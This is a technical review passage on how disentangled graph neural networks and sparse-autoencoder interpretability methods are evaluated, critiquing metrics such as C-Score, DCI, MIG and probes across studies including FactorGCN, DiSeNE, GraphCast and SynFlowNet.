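Real graphs rarely come with a record of the factors that produced them, so researchers need something else to compare the latent factors against. A good choice is an attribute that the dataset records but the model never receives. After training, researchers can check whether the latent factors recover that attribute.

### Molecules with hidden bond types

Yang and colleagues ran this kind of test on ZINC, a dataset of molecules in which every bond has a recorded type, such as single or double. They trained FactorGCN, DisenGCN and GAT to predict a numerical property of each molecule without giving them the bond types. They then treated the bonds of each type as one true graph and compared these graphs with the learned factor graphs, using the edge edit distance and C-Score from their synthetic tests.

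| Model | Prediction error | Edit distance (lower is better) | C-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.503 | – | – |
| GAT | 0.479 | 15.5 ± 6.1 | 0.309 ± 0.013 |
| DisenGCN | 0.538 | 14.1 ± 6.2 | 0.342 ± 0.034 |
| FactorGCN | 0.366 | 12.7 ± 5.3 | 0.441 ± 0.012 |
| GatedGCN, with the bond types | 0.363 | – | – |

FactorGCN's C-Score is 0.10 higher than DisenGCN's, and this gap is about three times the larger of the two methods' spreads. The edit distances are less conclusive because the two averages differ by less than 3, while each method's distance varies by 5 or 6.

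A C-Score of 0.441 means that, on average, a bond type matches its usual factor graph in fewer than half of the molecules. Yang and colleagues give no scores for random factor graphs on ZINC, and these could score fairly well if one bond type is very common. For example, in a molecule with 25 bonds, 18 of them single, a factor graph that kept 18 bonds at random would include about 13 of the single ones.

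Bond type is a real attribute, not one added by an experimenter, but it may be the wrong standard for judging the factors of a model trained to predict a molecular property. Such a model can learn any grouping of bonds that improves its predictions. Separating bonds inside rings from bonds outside them might help more than separating single from double bonds. A network that did this would get a low C-Score even though it had found a real chemical distinction. A low score therefore doesn't show that the factors are meaningless, though a high score would be good evidence of a match.

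Some bond types also follow from the atoms involved. Fluorine forms only single bonds, for instance, so a network can identify those without finding any hidden relation. Carbon–carbon bonds are harder to identify because they can be single, double or triple. If each atom's only input feature is its element, FactorGCN's first layer has to give every carbon–carbon bond the same weight. Only later layers, whose vectors include information about the surrounding atoms, can distinguish them.

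Yang and colleagues emphasise that FactorGCN predicts the property almost as well as GatedGCN, which received the bond types. The C-Score suggests that FactorGCN recovered those types only partly, so recovering them may not fully explain its accuracy. It may have used other groupings, or the atoms and their arrangement may already contain most of the relevant information. Better recovery also doesn't always accompany better prediction, as DisenGCN has a higher C-Score than GAT but a larger error than even the plain GCN.

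### Generators scored against fragments and shapes

Generative models that were not designed to separate factors provide a useful baseline. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Steerable Factors When Graph Deep Generative Models Are Entangled*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind IPGDN, measured how well three pretrained models separate factors. MoFlow and HierVAE generate molecules, and PointFlow generates three-dimensional shapes as clouds of points, which can be treated as graphs by linking nearby points.

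For the molecules, the factors were the presence or absence of 11 chemical fragments, such as ethers and amides. For the point clouds, they were 75 descriptors of shape and viewpoint, each split at its median into high and low values. Besides the scores introduced earlier, the researchers used BetaVAE, which resembles the FactorVAE score, and SAP, which is based on how well single coordinates predict each factor.

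| Model and data | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | MIG | DCI | Modularity | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoFlow, ZINC250K | 0.260 | 0.175 | 0.031 | 0.953 | 0.620 | 0.009 |
| HierVAE, ChEMBL | 0.178 | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.114 | 0.606 | 0.026 |
| PointFlow, aeroplanes | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.160 | 0.745 | 0.022 |

The FactorVAE scores are all about twice the level of random guessing, which is 1/11 for the fragments and 1/75 for the shape descriptors. A MIG of 0.03 means the best coordinate for a factor removes only 3% more of the uncertainty about it than the second best. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are generally entangled, and most of the scores support this. MoFlow's DCI of 0.953 is an exception, since it would normally indicate almost perfect disentanglement.

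DCI and MIG can disagree this much because DCI gives full credit to a coordinate that is useful for only one factor, however weakly. Long codes can therefore score well on DCI by chance. Suppose a code has 6,000 coordinates, and the decision trees for each of the 11 fragments use 30 of them, chosen practically at random. About 95% of the coordinates used for one fragment are then not used for any other. If all the used coordinates are equally important, the DCI score is about 0.99, but MIG is low because the information about each fragment is spread over 30 coordinates.

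This may have happened with MoFlow. The model is invertible, so its code has to be as large as its input, and the molecules in ZINC250K are larger than those in QM9, another dataset in the study. MoFlow's DCI was lower on QM9 (0.73) than on ZINC250K, as expected under this explanation. HierVAE, which compresses molecules into a shorter code, had a DCI of 0.24 on QM9 and 0.11 on ChEMBL. Comparing MoFlow with a random code of the same length would test the explanation directly.

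The fragments are also imperfect as ground truth. Two of them, "carbonyl oxygen" and "carbonyl oxygen, excluding carboxylic acids", largely coincide. A coordinate that tracked carbonyl groups perfectly would help to predict both about equally, so its DCI score would be only 0.71. The fragments are useful for describing molecules, but they aren't necessarily separate causes of the differences between molecules. Coordinates with low scores don't match these fragments, but they could still match something else.

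### Factors compared with labels

DiGGR assigns each node to one latent factor, so these assignments can be compared with known node labels. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules with seven types of atom, *Disentangled Generative Graph Representation Learning* reports a normalised mutual information of 0.5458 between factors and atom types. This measure is 0 if the two groupings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

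Unlike the bond types in ZINC, which were withheld, the atom types are node features that DiGGR receives as input. A model that copied each atom's type into its factor assignment would therefore score 1. The result shows that the factors preserve some of the input, which is much weaker than recovering something hidden. The paper also describes the factors as meaningful for the task, but the task on MUTAG is to classify whole molecules, not atoms.

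Another comparison uses PPI, a network of interacting proteins with many possible functions. The researchers measured how well each factor predicts the 20 most common functions and found that the highest scores were mostly for the most frequent ones. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, would produce this pattern even if the factors were useless. A random ranking scores about 0.40 for a function that 40% of proteins have and about 0.10 for one that 10% have. Subtracting each function's frequency from its score would be a simple correction.

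### A subgraph for every dimension

DiSeNE, introduced by Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla (2024), in *Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning*, connects each dimension of a node's vector to a visible part of the graph. It trains the vectors so that nodes that occur close together on random walks have large dot products. A dot product is a sum over dimensions, so each dimension d makes an exact contribution h_d(u)h_d(v) to the score of the edge between u and v. DiSeNE compares this contribution with its average over all edges:

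φ_d(u,v) = h_d(u)h_d(v) − average of h_d(u′)h_d(v′) over all edges (u′,v′)

The explanation of dimension d is the subgraph of edges for which φ_d is positive. Suppose Anna has the vector (2, 0.1) and Ben has (1.5, 0.2), so the two dimensions contribute 3.0 and 0.02 to their edge. If the average contributions are 0.8 and 0.5, the values of φ are 2.2 and −0.48, and the edge belongs only to the subgraph for the first dimension.

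A penalty discourages different dimensions from involving the same nodes. Empty dimensions would also avoid this penalty, so another term rewards the model for using all dimensions about equally. Together with non-negative vectors, these terms favour some axes over their rotations. They favour the axes that divide the graph into groups with little overlap, whether or not those groups had different causes.

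The main test on real graphs compares each dimension's subgraph with the graph's communities, which are densely connected groups of nodes. Each dimension's score combines precision and recall for its best-matching community, and the final score is the average over 128 dimensions. The table compares DiSeNE's convolutional version with DeepWalk, an older method based on random walks, and with two versions of DINE, which modifies existing vectors to make them easier to interpret.

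| Method | Cora | Wiki | Facebook | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | 0.363 | 0.356 | 0.602 | 0.281 |
| DeepWalk with DINE | 0.511 | 0.496 | 0.813 | 0.569 |
| Graph autoencoder with DINE | 0.569 | 0.591 | 0.843 | 0.484 |
| DiSeNE | 0.834 | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.515 |

DiSeNE does much better on three of the four graphs, with tiny variation between runs. Its dimensions are also easier to locate in the graph. On Cora, a dimension's values follow distance to its own subgraph 5.3 times as closely as distance to the other dimensions' subgraphs, compared with 1.1 times for DeepWalk. However, DiSeNE is slightly worse at link prediction on Cora, scoring 0.885 compared with 0.926 for the best method.

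These results are good evidence that a reader can describe DiSeNE's dimensions as clusters of nodes. They are weaker evidence about causes, because communities are patterns in the same edges that the model learned to reproduce. Piaggesi and colleagues say that communities are usually a reasonable ground truth for real graphs. But the ground truth for Cora has 28 communities, while its papers have only seven subject labels, so it would be hard to argue that each community has its own cause. In Anna's town, colleagues who also climb together would form one community produced by two kinds of tie. The score also uses the best match for each dimension, so it doesn't penalize a model for communities that no dimension matches.

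In the journal version, Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla (2025) rename this score from "comprehensibility" to "topological alignment". They suggest that protein complexes may be better explanations than communities in biological networks, as may roles such as hubs and bridges in social networks. This might help explain the lower score on PPI.

The 2024 version also includes tests on graphs with 32 planted groups of ten fully connected nodes. A classifier learned to predict missing edges from DiSeNE's vectors, and the researchers checked whether the dimensions it relied on matched the right group. DiSeNE scored between 0.90 and 0.97, while methods without special measures for interpretability scored at most 0.25. The planted groups are dense clusters, which suit DiSeNE's design particularly well. The researchers also chose the number of dimensions that gave each method its best score, which isn't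 possible on a graph whose groups are unknown.

### Better accuracy

Many papers offer better predictions as the main evidence for their factors. But accuracy can also improve because of extra parameters, layers or computation, or restrictions that reduce overfitting. Yang and colleagues' results on Pattern, a node classification dataset, illustrate how loosely accuracy depends on disentangling factors. FactorGCN, a disentangled network, scored 86.6%, but GIN, an ordinary GNN, scored 85.6%, and two other disentangled networks, DisenGCN and IPGDN, scored only 75.0% and 78.7%.

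*Link Prediction on Heterophilic Graphs via Disentangled Representation Learning* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduces DisenLink, a network for graphs in which connected nodes are often dissimilar overall. For each pair of connected nodes, DisenLink finds the channel in which they are most alike and passes messages only in that channel. This avoids the blending that DisenGCN's probabilities cause at temperature 1. DisenLink had the highest AUC on nine of ten such graphs, leading by up to 5 points.

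Separate channels alone can't explain the improvement, because DisenGCN did worse than an ordinary variational graph autoencoder on eight of the ten graphs. DisenLink has its own decoder, which gives more weight to the channels in which two nodes are similar, whereas DisenGCN used the plain dot product in these tests. Running DisenGCN with DisenLink's decoder would help separate the two effects. Zhou and colleagues test DisenLink's components individually and examine whether its factors are distinguishable, but they note that the true factor behind each link is unknown.

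On a Facebook network from Johns Hopkins University, DisenLink's AUC was 97.5%, but a simple formula based on the number of shared friends reached 96.1%, which left little room for hidden factors to improve accuracy. The dataset also records educational details for each student. If one of these, such as field of study, were hidden from the model and a single channel recovered it, that would be better evidence that the channels match real factors than a further gain in AUC.

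In the DiGGR paper's comparison on MUTAG, DisenSemi, which keeps its factors separate through several layers, classified 92.6% of molecules correctly, compared with 88.2% for GraphMAE, which has no factors. But DisenSemi used about 23 times as much computation and memory, and it learned its representation partly from labels, which GraphMAE did not. The extra computation alone doesn't explain the higher accuracy, since AutoGCL, which also has no factors, used even more and scored 88.6%. A fair test would give DisenSemi and a network without factors the same labels and similar amounts of computation and memory.

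DiGGR's own ablation is closer to this standard. The researchers replaced its learned groups of nodes with random ones and left the rest of the network unchanged. Accuracy fell from 77.7% to 75.7% on IMDB-B, a dataset of networks of actors, and from 85.0% to 84.0% on Cora. The learned groups are therefore more useful than random ones, but they needn't match the real factors, because any grouping related to the labels could help.

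Accuracy is also a poor guide to the number of factors. DiGGR, which is equivalent to GraphMAE when it uses a single factor, usually did best with two to four. But across settings from 1 to 16 factors, its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.58 points on MUTAG and 0.25 on Cora. Differences this small can't reliably distinguish a graph with three real factors from one with eight.

### A split with a known meaning

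*ST-TGExplainer* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by defining in advance what the parts should mean. Its network predicts future interactions from a record of past ones, such as messages between students. It selects the past interactions that matter most for a prediction and divides them into "stability" (repeated contacts) and "transition" (new or rare ones). If Anna has messaged Ben twelve times and Dev once, Ben should count mainly towards stability and Dev towards transition.

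The method weights stability by p and transition by 1 − p, where p is a learned function of the number of past contacts. This makes the split easy to inspect, although the published formula doesn't force p to rise with the number of contacts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on heuristics and may be less robust on some datasets.

They also compare the full model with a version that has no split and with versions that keep only one part. Average precision (AP) measures how well the model ranks real interactions above false ones. Agreement measures how often the prediction stays the same when the model receives only a small, highly ranked part of the history. All numbers are percentages.

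| Version | Wikipedia AP | Wikipedia agreement | UCI AP | UCI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 99.2 | 92.5 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| No split | 98.1 | 88.6 | 96.1 | 88.1 |
| Stability only | 98.0 | 87.9 | 91.8 | 84.7 |
| Transition only | 96.4 | 77.6 | 93.6 | 85.2 |

The split improves prediction slightly and agreement considerably, but the results for each part alone are more informative. The stability part does better on Wikipedia, where 88% of interactions are repeats, and the transition part does better on UCI, where only 66% are. One would expect this pattern if the parts contain roughly what their names suggest.

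The gain over the version without a split is harder to interpret, because the full model also has a second branch and a network that combines the two. A random split of the selected history, like DiGGR's random groups, would control for this. Even a perfect split by frequency wouldn't identify the causes of the contacts. Anna may message a colleague and her sister every day, so both work and family would fall under stability.

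### Correlation maps and plots

Many papers show a correlation map with blocks along the diagonal, like the one for DisenGCN. The DiGGR paper shows one for Cora and concludes that the factors capture largely complementary information. This is reasonable evidence that the channels differ, but part of the pattern may come from the architecture. DiGGR computes each block from a different weighted copy of the graph, so numbers within a block share more of their input than numbers in different blocks.

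A wrong split, such as one into local and distant contacts, can produce equally clear blocks in a correlation map if its parts vary independently across people. In Yang and colleagues' tests on synthetic graphs, GAT's features look more independent in the correlation maps than those of the GCN and the MLP. But GAT recovered the planted graphs less well than its map suggests, and its C-Score on the same data was below that of random factor graphs.

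Two-dimensional plots are even weaker evidence, because they discard most of the information in the vectors. The DiGGR paper plots the atoms of MUTAG and finds clear clusters for the three most common atom types. But atoms of the same type have identical input features, so some clustering would be likely even if the factors captured nothing beyond atom type.

Chen and colleagues plot the vectors for stability and transition on two datasets and find that they form separate groups. But the two parts could contain the same interactions at different strengths. For example, if the model gave every past interaction a weight of 0.9 for stability and 0.1 for transition, the vectors could still form two groups in the plot. The penalty on dependence discourages this solution, and the ablation gives some evidence against it.

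### Correlated factors

Evidence that the learned factors are independent is also less reassuring if the real factors are correlated. *Context-Aware Interpretable Representations for Retrieval and Graph Convolutional Network Classification* raises this objection in its review of earlier work, with "ocean" and "blue" as the example, but doesn't test it against a disentangled model. Its own method describes each image by its similarity to a set of real examples, chosen to cover the dataset without too much repetition. This gives every dimension a clear meaning, but the method no longer aims to separate causes.

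Two of the fragments in Liu and colleagues' test, amides and carbonyl groups, are correlated because every amide contains a carbonyl group. Suppose 60% of molecules have a carbonyl group and 40% have an amide. Then two thirds of the molecules with a carbonyl group have an amide, and none of the others do. If the two fragments were independent, 40% of molecules would have an amide whether or not they had a carbonyl group. A model whose factors are exactly independent therefore can't have one factor that matches carbonyl groups and another that matches amides.

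In the 2025 version of the DiSeNE paper, Piaggesi and colleagues reply that φ_d measures how much a dimension contributes to an edge, even if other dimensions contribute too, so it remains valid when dimensions are correlated. This correctly describes the model's computation, because the contributions add up to the edge score even when they are correlated. But it only partly answers the objection, because DiSeNE's training still penalises dimensions that involve the same nodes. If Anna's colleagues are also her relatives, the penalty discourages DiSeNE from representing both relations accurately.

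ST-TGExplainer uses a milder penalty that discourages dependence between stability and transition only among events with the same label. The two can still be correlated overall if both are related to whether an interaction takes place. But the milder penalty wouldn't help with carbonyl groups and amides, which remain dependent even among molecules with the same label.

Sasaki's theorem on link weights and the results on interventions allow correlated factors, but both require extra information that the Facebook and citation networks in these tests lack. A model trained on these networks without its independence penalty would need some other basis for selecting the true factors.

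## Evidence from inside trained networks

An ordinary GNN has no channels reserved for separate factors, but it may still form recognisable features during training. Researchers can look for these features in the trained network, then alter one and see how the output changes. This tests what the network computes more directly than a correlation map or an accuracy score does.

### Features that share directions

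A feature here means a direction in the space of node or graph vectors that supports a prediction, such as "this node is part of a triangle". In superposition, the directions of several features overlap, often because the network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, three features can fit into two dimensions as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one feature is present at a time, it can always be identified from the vector. But the first coordinate responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so neither coordinate has a single meaning.

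Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, measured this overlap in GCN, GAT and GIN networks trained on two kinds of synthetic graph. In PAIRWISE, each graph is a chain of 20 nodes, most of which have one of 16 types, and the network predicts which types occur in two adjacent nodes. In CONJUNCTION, the graphs contain combinations of triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons. One label indicates whether a graph has both a triangle and a hexagon, and the other whether it has both a square and a pentagon. Each node's only input is its number of edges, so the network must detect the cycles through message passing.

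The researchers extracted features from PAIRWISE graphs by averaging the graph vectors of each class. For individual nodes and whole CONJUNCTION graphs, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a known property from a vector. The weights of a "part of a triangle" probe give the direction of that feature. One measure of overlap divides the number of features by the number of dimensions they effectively span, so four features spread over two dimensions score 2. Another compares the angles between features with the angles between random directions.

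In PAIRWISE, widening the last layer first reduced the overlap, then increased it at around 16 dimensions (the number of classes), and then reduced it again. Pertl and colleagues suggest that the overlap rises temporarily because the network uses the added dimensions to form more features. In the widest networks, the class averages were almost ideally separated, but the node features often overlapped about as much as random directions, or more.

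The networks in CONJUNCTION had 16 dimensions for four kinds of cycle. The table gives the percentage of 250 training runs in which at least one pair of cycle features was nearly parallel (absolute cosine above 0.9). Pooling combines the node vectors into a graph vector by taking the mean or maximum of each coordinate.

| Network | Nodes, mean pooling | Nodes, max pooling | Whole graph, mean pooling | Whole graph, max pooling |
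|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8 | 78.8 | 44.9 | 20.2 |
| GAT | 64.1 | 63.0 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| GIN | 44.4 | 41.2 | 1.1 | 9.2 |

Max pooling slightly reduced the overlap between node features in all three networks. Pertl and colleagues explain that a maximum can't record two cycles in a single coordinate, because it keeps only the larger value. But max pooling increased the overlap between whole-graph features in GAT and GIN. The architecture made a bigger difference than the pooling. Features overlapped most in the GCN, whose averaging blends neighbours most.

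The overlapping node features were usually triangles with squares, or pentagons with hexagons. Detectors for cycles of similar length rely on many of the same short walks that return to their starting node. After mean pooling in GIN, triangles instead aligned with hexagons, the pair that defines the first label. Pertl and colleagues attribute this to the task, but the data may contribute. Under the generator's rules, the presence of a triangle correlates at 0.47 with the presence of a hexagon and at −0.33 with that of a square. Correlated data therefore can't explain why triangles and squares shared a direction at the node level, so the architecture is a more convincing explanation there.

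These networks had four times as many dimensions as planted factors, yet in many of the accurate ones, factors still shared directions. So even extra dimensions and good accuracy don't justify treating each channel as a single factor. Pertl and colleagues didn't test disentangled GNNs, whose separate blocks might reduce the overlap. But if a channel in such a network responded to triangles, one would still need to check whether it also responded to squares.

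### Sparse features in a weather model

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate overlapping features after training. It rewrites a vector v as

v ≈ α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + αₙwₙ + b,

where the directions wⱼ form a large learned dictionary, b is a constant offset, and only a few of the activations αⱼ are non-zero for any given vector. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied this method to GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model. The core of GraphCast is a GNN with 16 message-passing layers and 40,962 nodes spread over the globe. The researchers ran it on 40 years of weather data and collected the 512 numbers at each node after the eighth layer. Their main dictionary had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at a node.

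The dictionary's training made no reference to known weather phenomena, so the researchers looked for matches afterwards. They tested how well each feature alone identified the nodes that people had marked as tropical cyclones on maps. The best feature had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best of the 512 original numbers. Only about one node in 10,000 lay inside a cyclone, so 0.48 is far above chance, but the feature still misses many marked nodes or flags many unmarked ones.

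The sparse autoencoders had a smaller advantage for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of water vapour. A single original number reached an F1 of 0.30, and all but one of the sparse autoencoders scored higher. For atmospheric blocking, the third phenomenon on the maps, no feature scored above 0.1.

Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year. This is potentially the most interesting match because GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. If the match is real, the network has inferred a hidden cause from its effects on the atmosphere. But any polar feature with a yearly cycle will correlate with sea ice, and MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. A stricter test would subtract the average seasonal cycle and check whether the features' activations are still unusual in years with unusually little ice.

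The researchers also trained a dictionary on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features had daily and yearly cycles too, because the weather data contain them. These features mainly marked particular regions of the globe, whereas the trained network's features looked more like weather. The researchers made this comparison by eye, so a cyclone score for the untrained network would be useful.

Some of GraphCast's features followed the grid it computes on rather than the weather. Certain nodes of this grid have long-range connections that others lack, and the network's vectors reflect the difference. These features describe the network correctly but don't correspond to any generative factor. Dictionaries with 2,048 or 4,096 features matched cyclones best, possibly because larger ones split cyclones into regional types. The number of factors in the weather therefore can't be inferred from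 the number of features.

MacMillan and Ouellette then altered the cyclone feature during forecasts of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. At each of the 40 steps in the ten-day forecasts, they multiplied the feature's activation by 1 + γ and left the rest of the eighth layer's vectors unchanged. Raising γ from −0.5 to 0.5 steadily strengthened the predicted storm. The highest value produced a runaway, unphysical storm, but at the others Ida kept roughly its usual path and weakened over land. At intermediate values, the wind speeds also stayed in balance with the pressure differences around the eye.

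This is good evidence that the feature affects GraphCast's forecast of storm strength. The physical balance is harder to interpret because, as the researchers note, later layers may have corrected an unrealistic change. Even a perfect cyclone feature would not recover a hidden cause, because a cyclone is a pattern in the winds and pressures that GraphCast receives as input.

Multiplying a single feature doesn't work for every factor. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, studied a GNN that simulates fluid flowing past a cylinder and shedding vortices at regular intervals. They tried to shift its predicted vortices by eight time steps, about a third of a cycle. Describing a position in a cycle takes two numbers, such as the sine and cosine of an angle. Doubling both only makes the oscillation larger, so changing its timing alone requires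 rotating the pair.

| Edit | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| Rotate pairs of sparse features | 26.1% |
| Rotate pairs of principal components | 16.0% |
| Rotate pairs of the original numbers | 4.1% |
| Add a constant to single sparse features | 0.0% |
| Multiply single sparse features | −118.6% |
| Fix single sparse features at a constant | −494.1% |

Editing the sparse features gave the best results, but still left an error about as large as the target signal. Hu and colleagues chose the settings on the same simulation they used for the final test, so the percentages may be somewhat optimistic. Still, the comparison shows that it may take a pair of features to represent one real factor, which testing each feature alone would miss.

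### What an untrained network already contains

Researchers often use probes to show that a network has learned something, but a probe can also detect information the network never learned. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) demonstrate this in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* with SynFlowNet, which builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients using documented reactions. They trained linear probes to predict eleven chemical properties of 32,054 molecules from SynFlowNet's internal vectors, which come from a graph transformer, a type of GNN that uses attention.

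Training improved the probes' results only slightly. Probes on the trained network predicted molecular size with an R² of 0.996 and identified molecules containing halogens almost perfectly, but compared with the same architecture with random weights, training raised no property's score by more than 0.036. For an established measure of drug-likeness, the reward used to train SynFlowNet, R² was 0.586 with trained weights and 0.581 with random ones. The researchers tested only one set of random weights, though the gaps are so small that another set would probably not change the conclusion.

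A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a molecule has c carbon atoms and f fluorine atoms, and random weights turn these counts into h₁ = 0.3c + 0.8f and h₂ = 0.9c − 0.2f. Then

f = (0.9h₁ − 0.3h₂) / 0.78,

so a linear probe can recover the number of fluorine atoms exactly. The network has merely carried its input forward in a scrambled form.

SynFlowNet must have learned something that these probes don't detect, since the trained network builds high-scoring molecules and the untrained one can't. The same comparison with an untrained network would take little compute for disentangled GNNs. For example, the C-Score of an untrained FactorGCN would show how much of the trained model's match with planted graphs comes from the architecture and the input features.

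A S and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the vectors. In a typical run, separate features responded to fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine, and another responded to boron. Removing one feature often damaged the prediction of one property 8 to 23 times as much as it damaged predictions of the others on average. This intervention measures only what probes can recover. They didn't rerun the generation of molecules, so the result doesn't show that SynFlowNet uses these features to choose its next step. They also didn't train a sparse autoencoder on the untrained network, which might have the same halogen features.

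### Directions for steering a generator

Generated molecules can be edited without a disentangled representation. Liu and colleagues found that the latent spaces of MoFlow and HierVAE were entangled, and also developed GraphCG, which looks for useful directions in such a space while the generator stays fixed. It learns ten directions at once. In the simplest version, an edit adds αd to a molecule's code, where d is a direction and α is a step size between −3 and 3.

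The training objective favors a high dot product between two edited codes that have moved in the same direction by the same step, and a low one between codes that have moved in different directions by different steps. Further penalties encourage the directions to differ from one another and to be sparse.

None of these terms refers to chemical structure. If the codes are spread evenly around the origin, as standard Gaussians are, rotating all ten directions together can change only the sparsity penalty. The rotation problem from the theory of disentanglement therefore affects learned directions as well as learned coordinates.

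To evaluate a direction, Liu and colleagues generate a sequence of 21 molecules at evenly spaced steps along it and measure each molecule's structural similarity to the middle one. They subtract the similarities for positive steps from 2, so that a perfectly steady sequence rises from one end to the other. The sequence monotonic ratio is the percentage of sequences that rise steadily and contain enough distinct values. The table shows this ratio for each method's best direction over 100 sequences. A sequence counts only if it has at least three distinct values and no reversals.

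| Method | MoFlow | HierVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 23 | 14 |
| Coordinate with the highest variance | 24 | 23 |
| SeFa | 4 | 4 |
| DisCo | 7 | – |
| GraphCG, pairs from one perturbed code | 32 | 40 |
| GraphCG, pairs from two random molecules | 25 | 42 |

SeFa and DisCo are earlier methods for finding directions, and DisCo can't be used with HierVAE. GraphCG clearly improves on all the alternatives for HierVAE. For MoFlow its advantage is smaller, and the version with random pairs is barely better than a random direction.

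People then inspected the molecules and named the directions. One HierVAE direction reduced the number of halogen atoms and another the number of hydroxyl groups, while others added amides or lengthened flexible chains. Such directions can help a chemist modify a molecule. But the score measures only how steadily a molecule moves away from its starting point, not whether anything else changes along the way.

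A direction can be useful without representing a true cause. Suppose a generator of social networks has two perpendicular axes, one for work ties and one for family ties. Each unit moved along a direction 80 degrees from the work axis raises work ties by 0.17 and family ties by 0.98. Someone who counted only work ties could call this "the work direction". In a linear space, every direction that isn't exactly perpendicular to the work axis would also change work ties at a constant rate.

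### Causes of a prediction

*OrphicX* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2022) is more explicit about causes, but the effect it studies is a GNN's prediction. It trains a variational graph autoencoder to explain an already trained GNN, whose weights stay fixed. The autoencoder gives each node a code with a "causal" part and a "spurious" part, and only changes to the causal part should affect the prediction. The causal part has only three numbers per node.

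Training maximises the information flow from the causal part to the prediction. This resembles mutual information but measures what happens when someone sets the causal part deliberately. The difference matters because node attributes can influence both the graph's structure and the prediction, which would create a misleading correlation. The method therefore holds the causal part z fixed and averages the GNN's prediction y over attributes X drawn from the whole dataset:

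P(y | do(z)) = Σ P(y | z, X) P(X), summed over X.

Other terms keep the reconstructed graphs realistic and favour a small explanatory subgraph that leads to the same prediction as the full graph. The averaging can combine one molecule's atoms with another's bonds. This can produce impossible molecules, and the GNN's response to them may be weak evidence of how it behaves on real ones.

Lin and colleagues tested the split on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations. They added random noise to one part of the code and measured the GNN's accuracy on the reconstructed graphs.

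| Standard deviation of the noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the causal part | 93.5% | 92.6% | 86.0% | 82.6% |
| Noise in the spurious part | 93.5% | 93.6% | 93.4% | 92.6% |

The causal part clearly matters more. But an autoencoder can leave some coordinates unused, and noise in those coordinates would not affect anything. Measuring how much the noise in the spurious part changed the reconstructed molecules would show whether that part contains real variation that the GNN ignores.

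The rotation problem applies here too. Even a perfect split would not separate one cause from another, because information flow depends on the causal part as a whole and not on its three numbers individually.

A cause of the prediction also needn't be a cause of the data. If a GNN relies on a harmless scaffold that is common among toxic molecules, as in the earlier example, OrphicX should include the scaffold in the causal part, although replacing it in a real molecule would leave the toxicity unchanged. Conversely, a factor that shaped the molecules belongs in the spurious part if the GNN ignores it. Lin and colleagues say they aim to analyse models, not data. Of the three claims about channels, their experiment supports the one about the network's computation.

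### Whether the same features return

If a sparse autoencoder finds features that really exist in a network, retraining it on the same vectors should recover them. A S and colleagues repeated their training with different random seeds and compared the resulting feature dictionaries. On average, a feature's best match in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random dictionaries. Only 2.7% of the features had a match above 0.5, a level that random directions never reached. A halogen feature found in one run may therefore not reappear in the next.

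Most research on this problem concerns language models, not GNNs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained on different amounts of data from the same language model. One type reconstructed the model's vectors nearly as well with 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) as with 500 million. But only 2% of the features it learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those it learned from 500 million, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence for individual features.

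Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that separate runs of standard sparse autoencoders sometimes share as few as 30% of their features. But they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between runs on a language model with TopK autoencoders, which allow only a fixed number of active features. In a synthetic test with 16 planted directions in eight dimensions, similarity to the true directions was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for the standard design. Random directions also match fairly well in so few dimensions, so 0.63 may be little better than chance.

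Song and colleagues connect this success to identifiability. If every vector is a sum of at most k dictionary directions, different sparse sums always give different vectors, and the data cover enough combinations, then the dictionary is unique up to order and scale. The number of examples in their theorem grows extremely fast, reaching 940,800 for 16 directions with three active at a time, although their experiment succeeded with 50,000.

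The theorem concerns the directions that make up the network's vectors, which need not match the factors behind the data. For example, GraphCast's grid is the same in every run, so its grid features might reappear reliably across runs without describing any weather.

A stable feature can also affect concepts other than the one it is named for. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using two language models, again not GNNs, and sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most sparse features correlated with only one of these concepts, but amplifying the best feature for one concept often changed the others too. The paper's selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on the values of the other concepts. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects together were larger than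 the intended effect, though they were spread over seven to nine other values.

When the researchers amplified two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The features therefore didn't interfere with each other, but each still changed several concepts. An equivalent test for GraphCast would amplify the cyclone feature and measure the effect on atmospheric rivers and ordinary storms as well as hurricanes.
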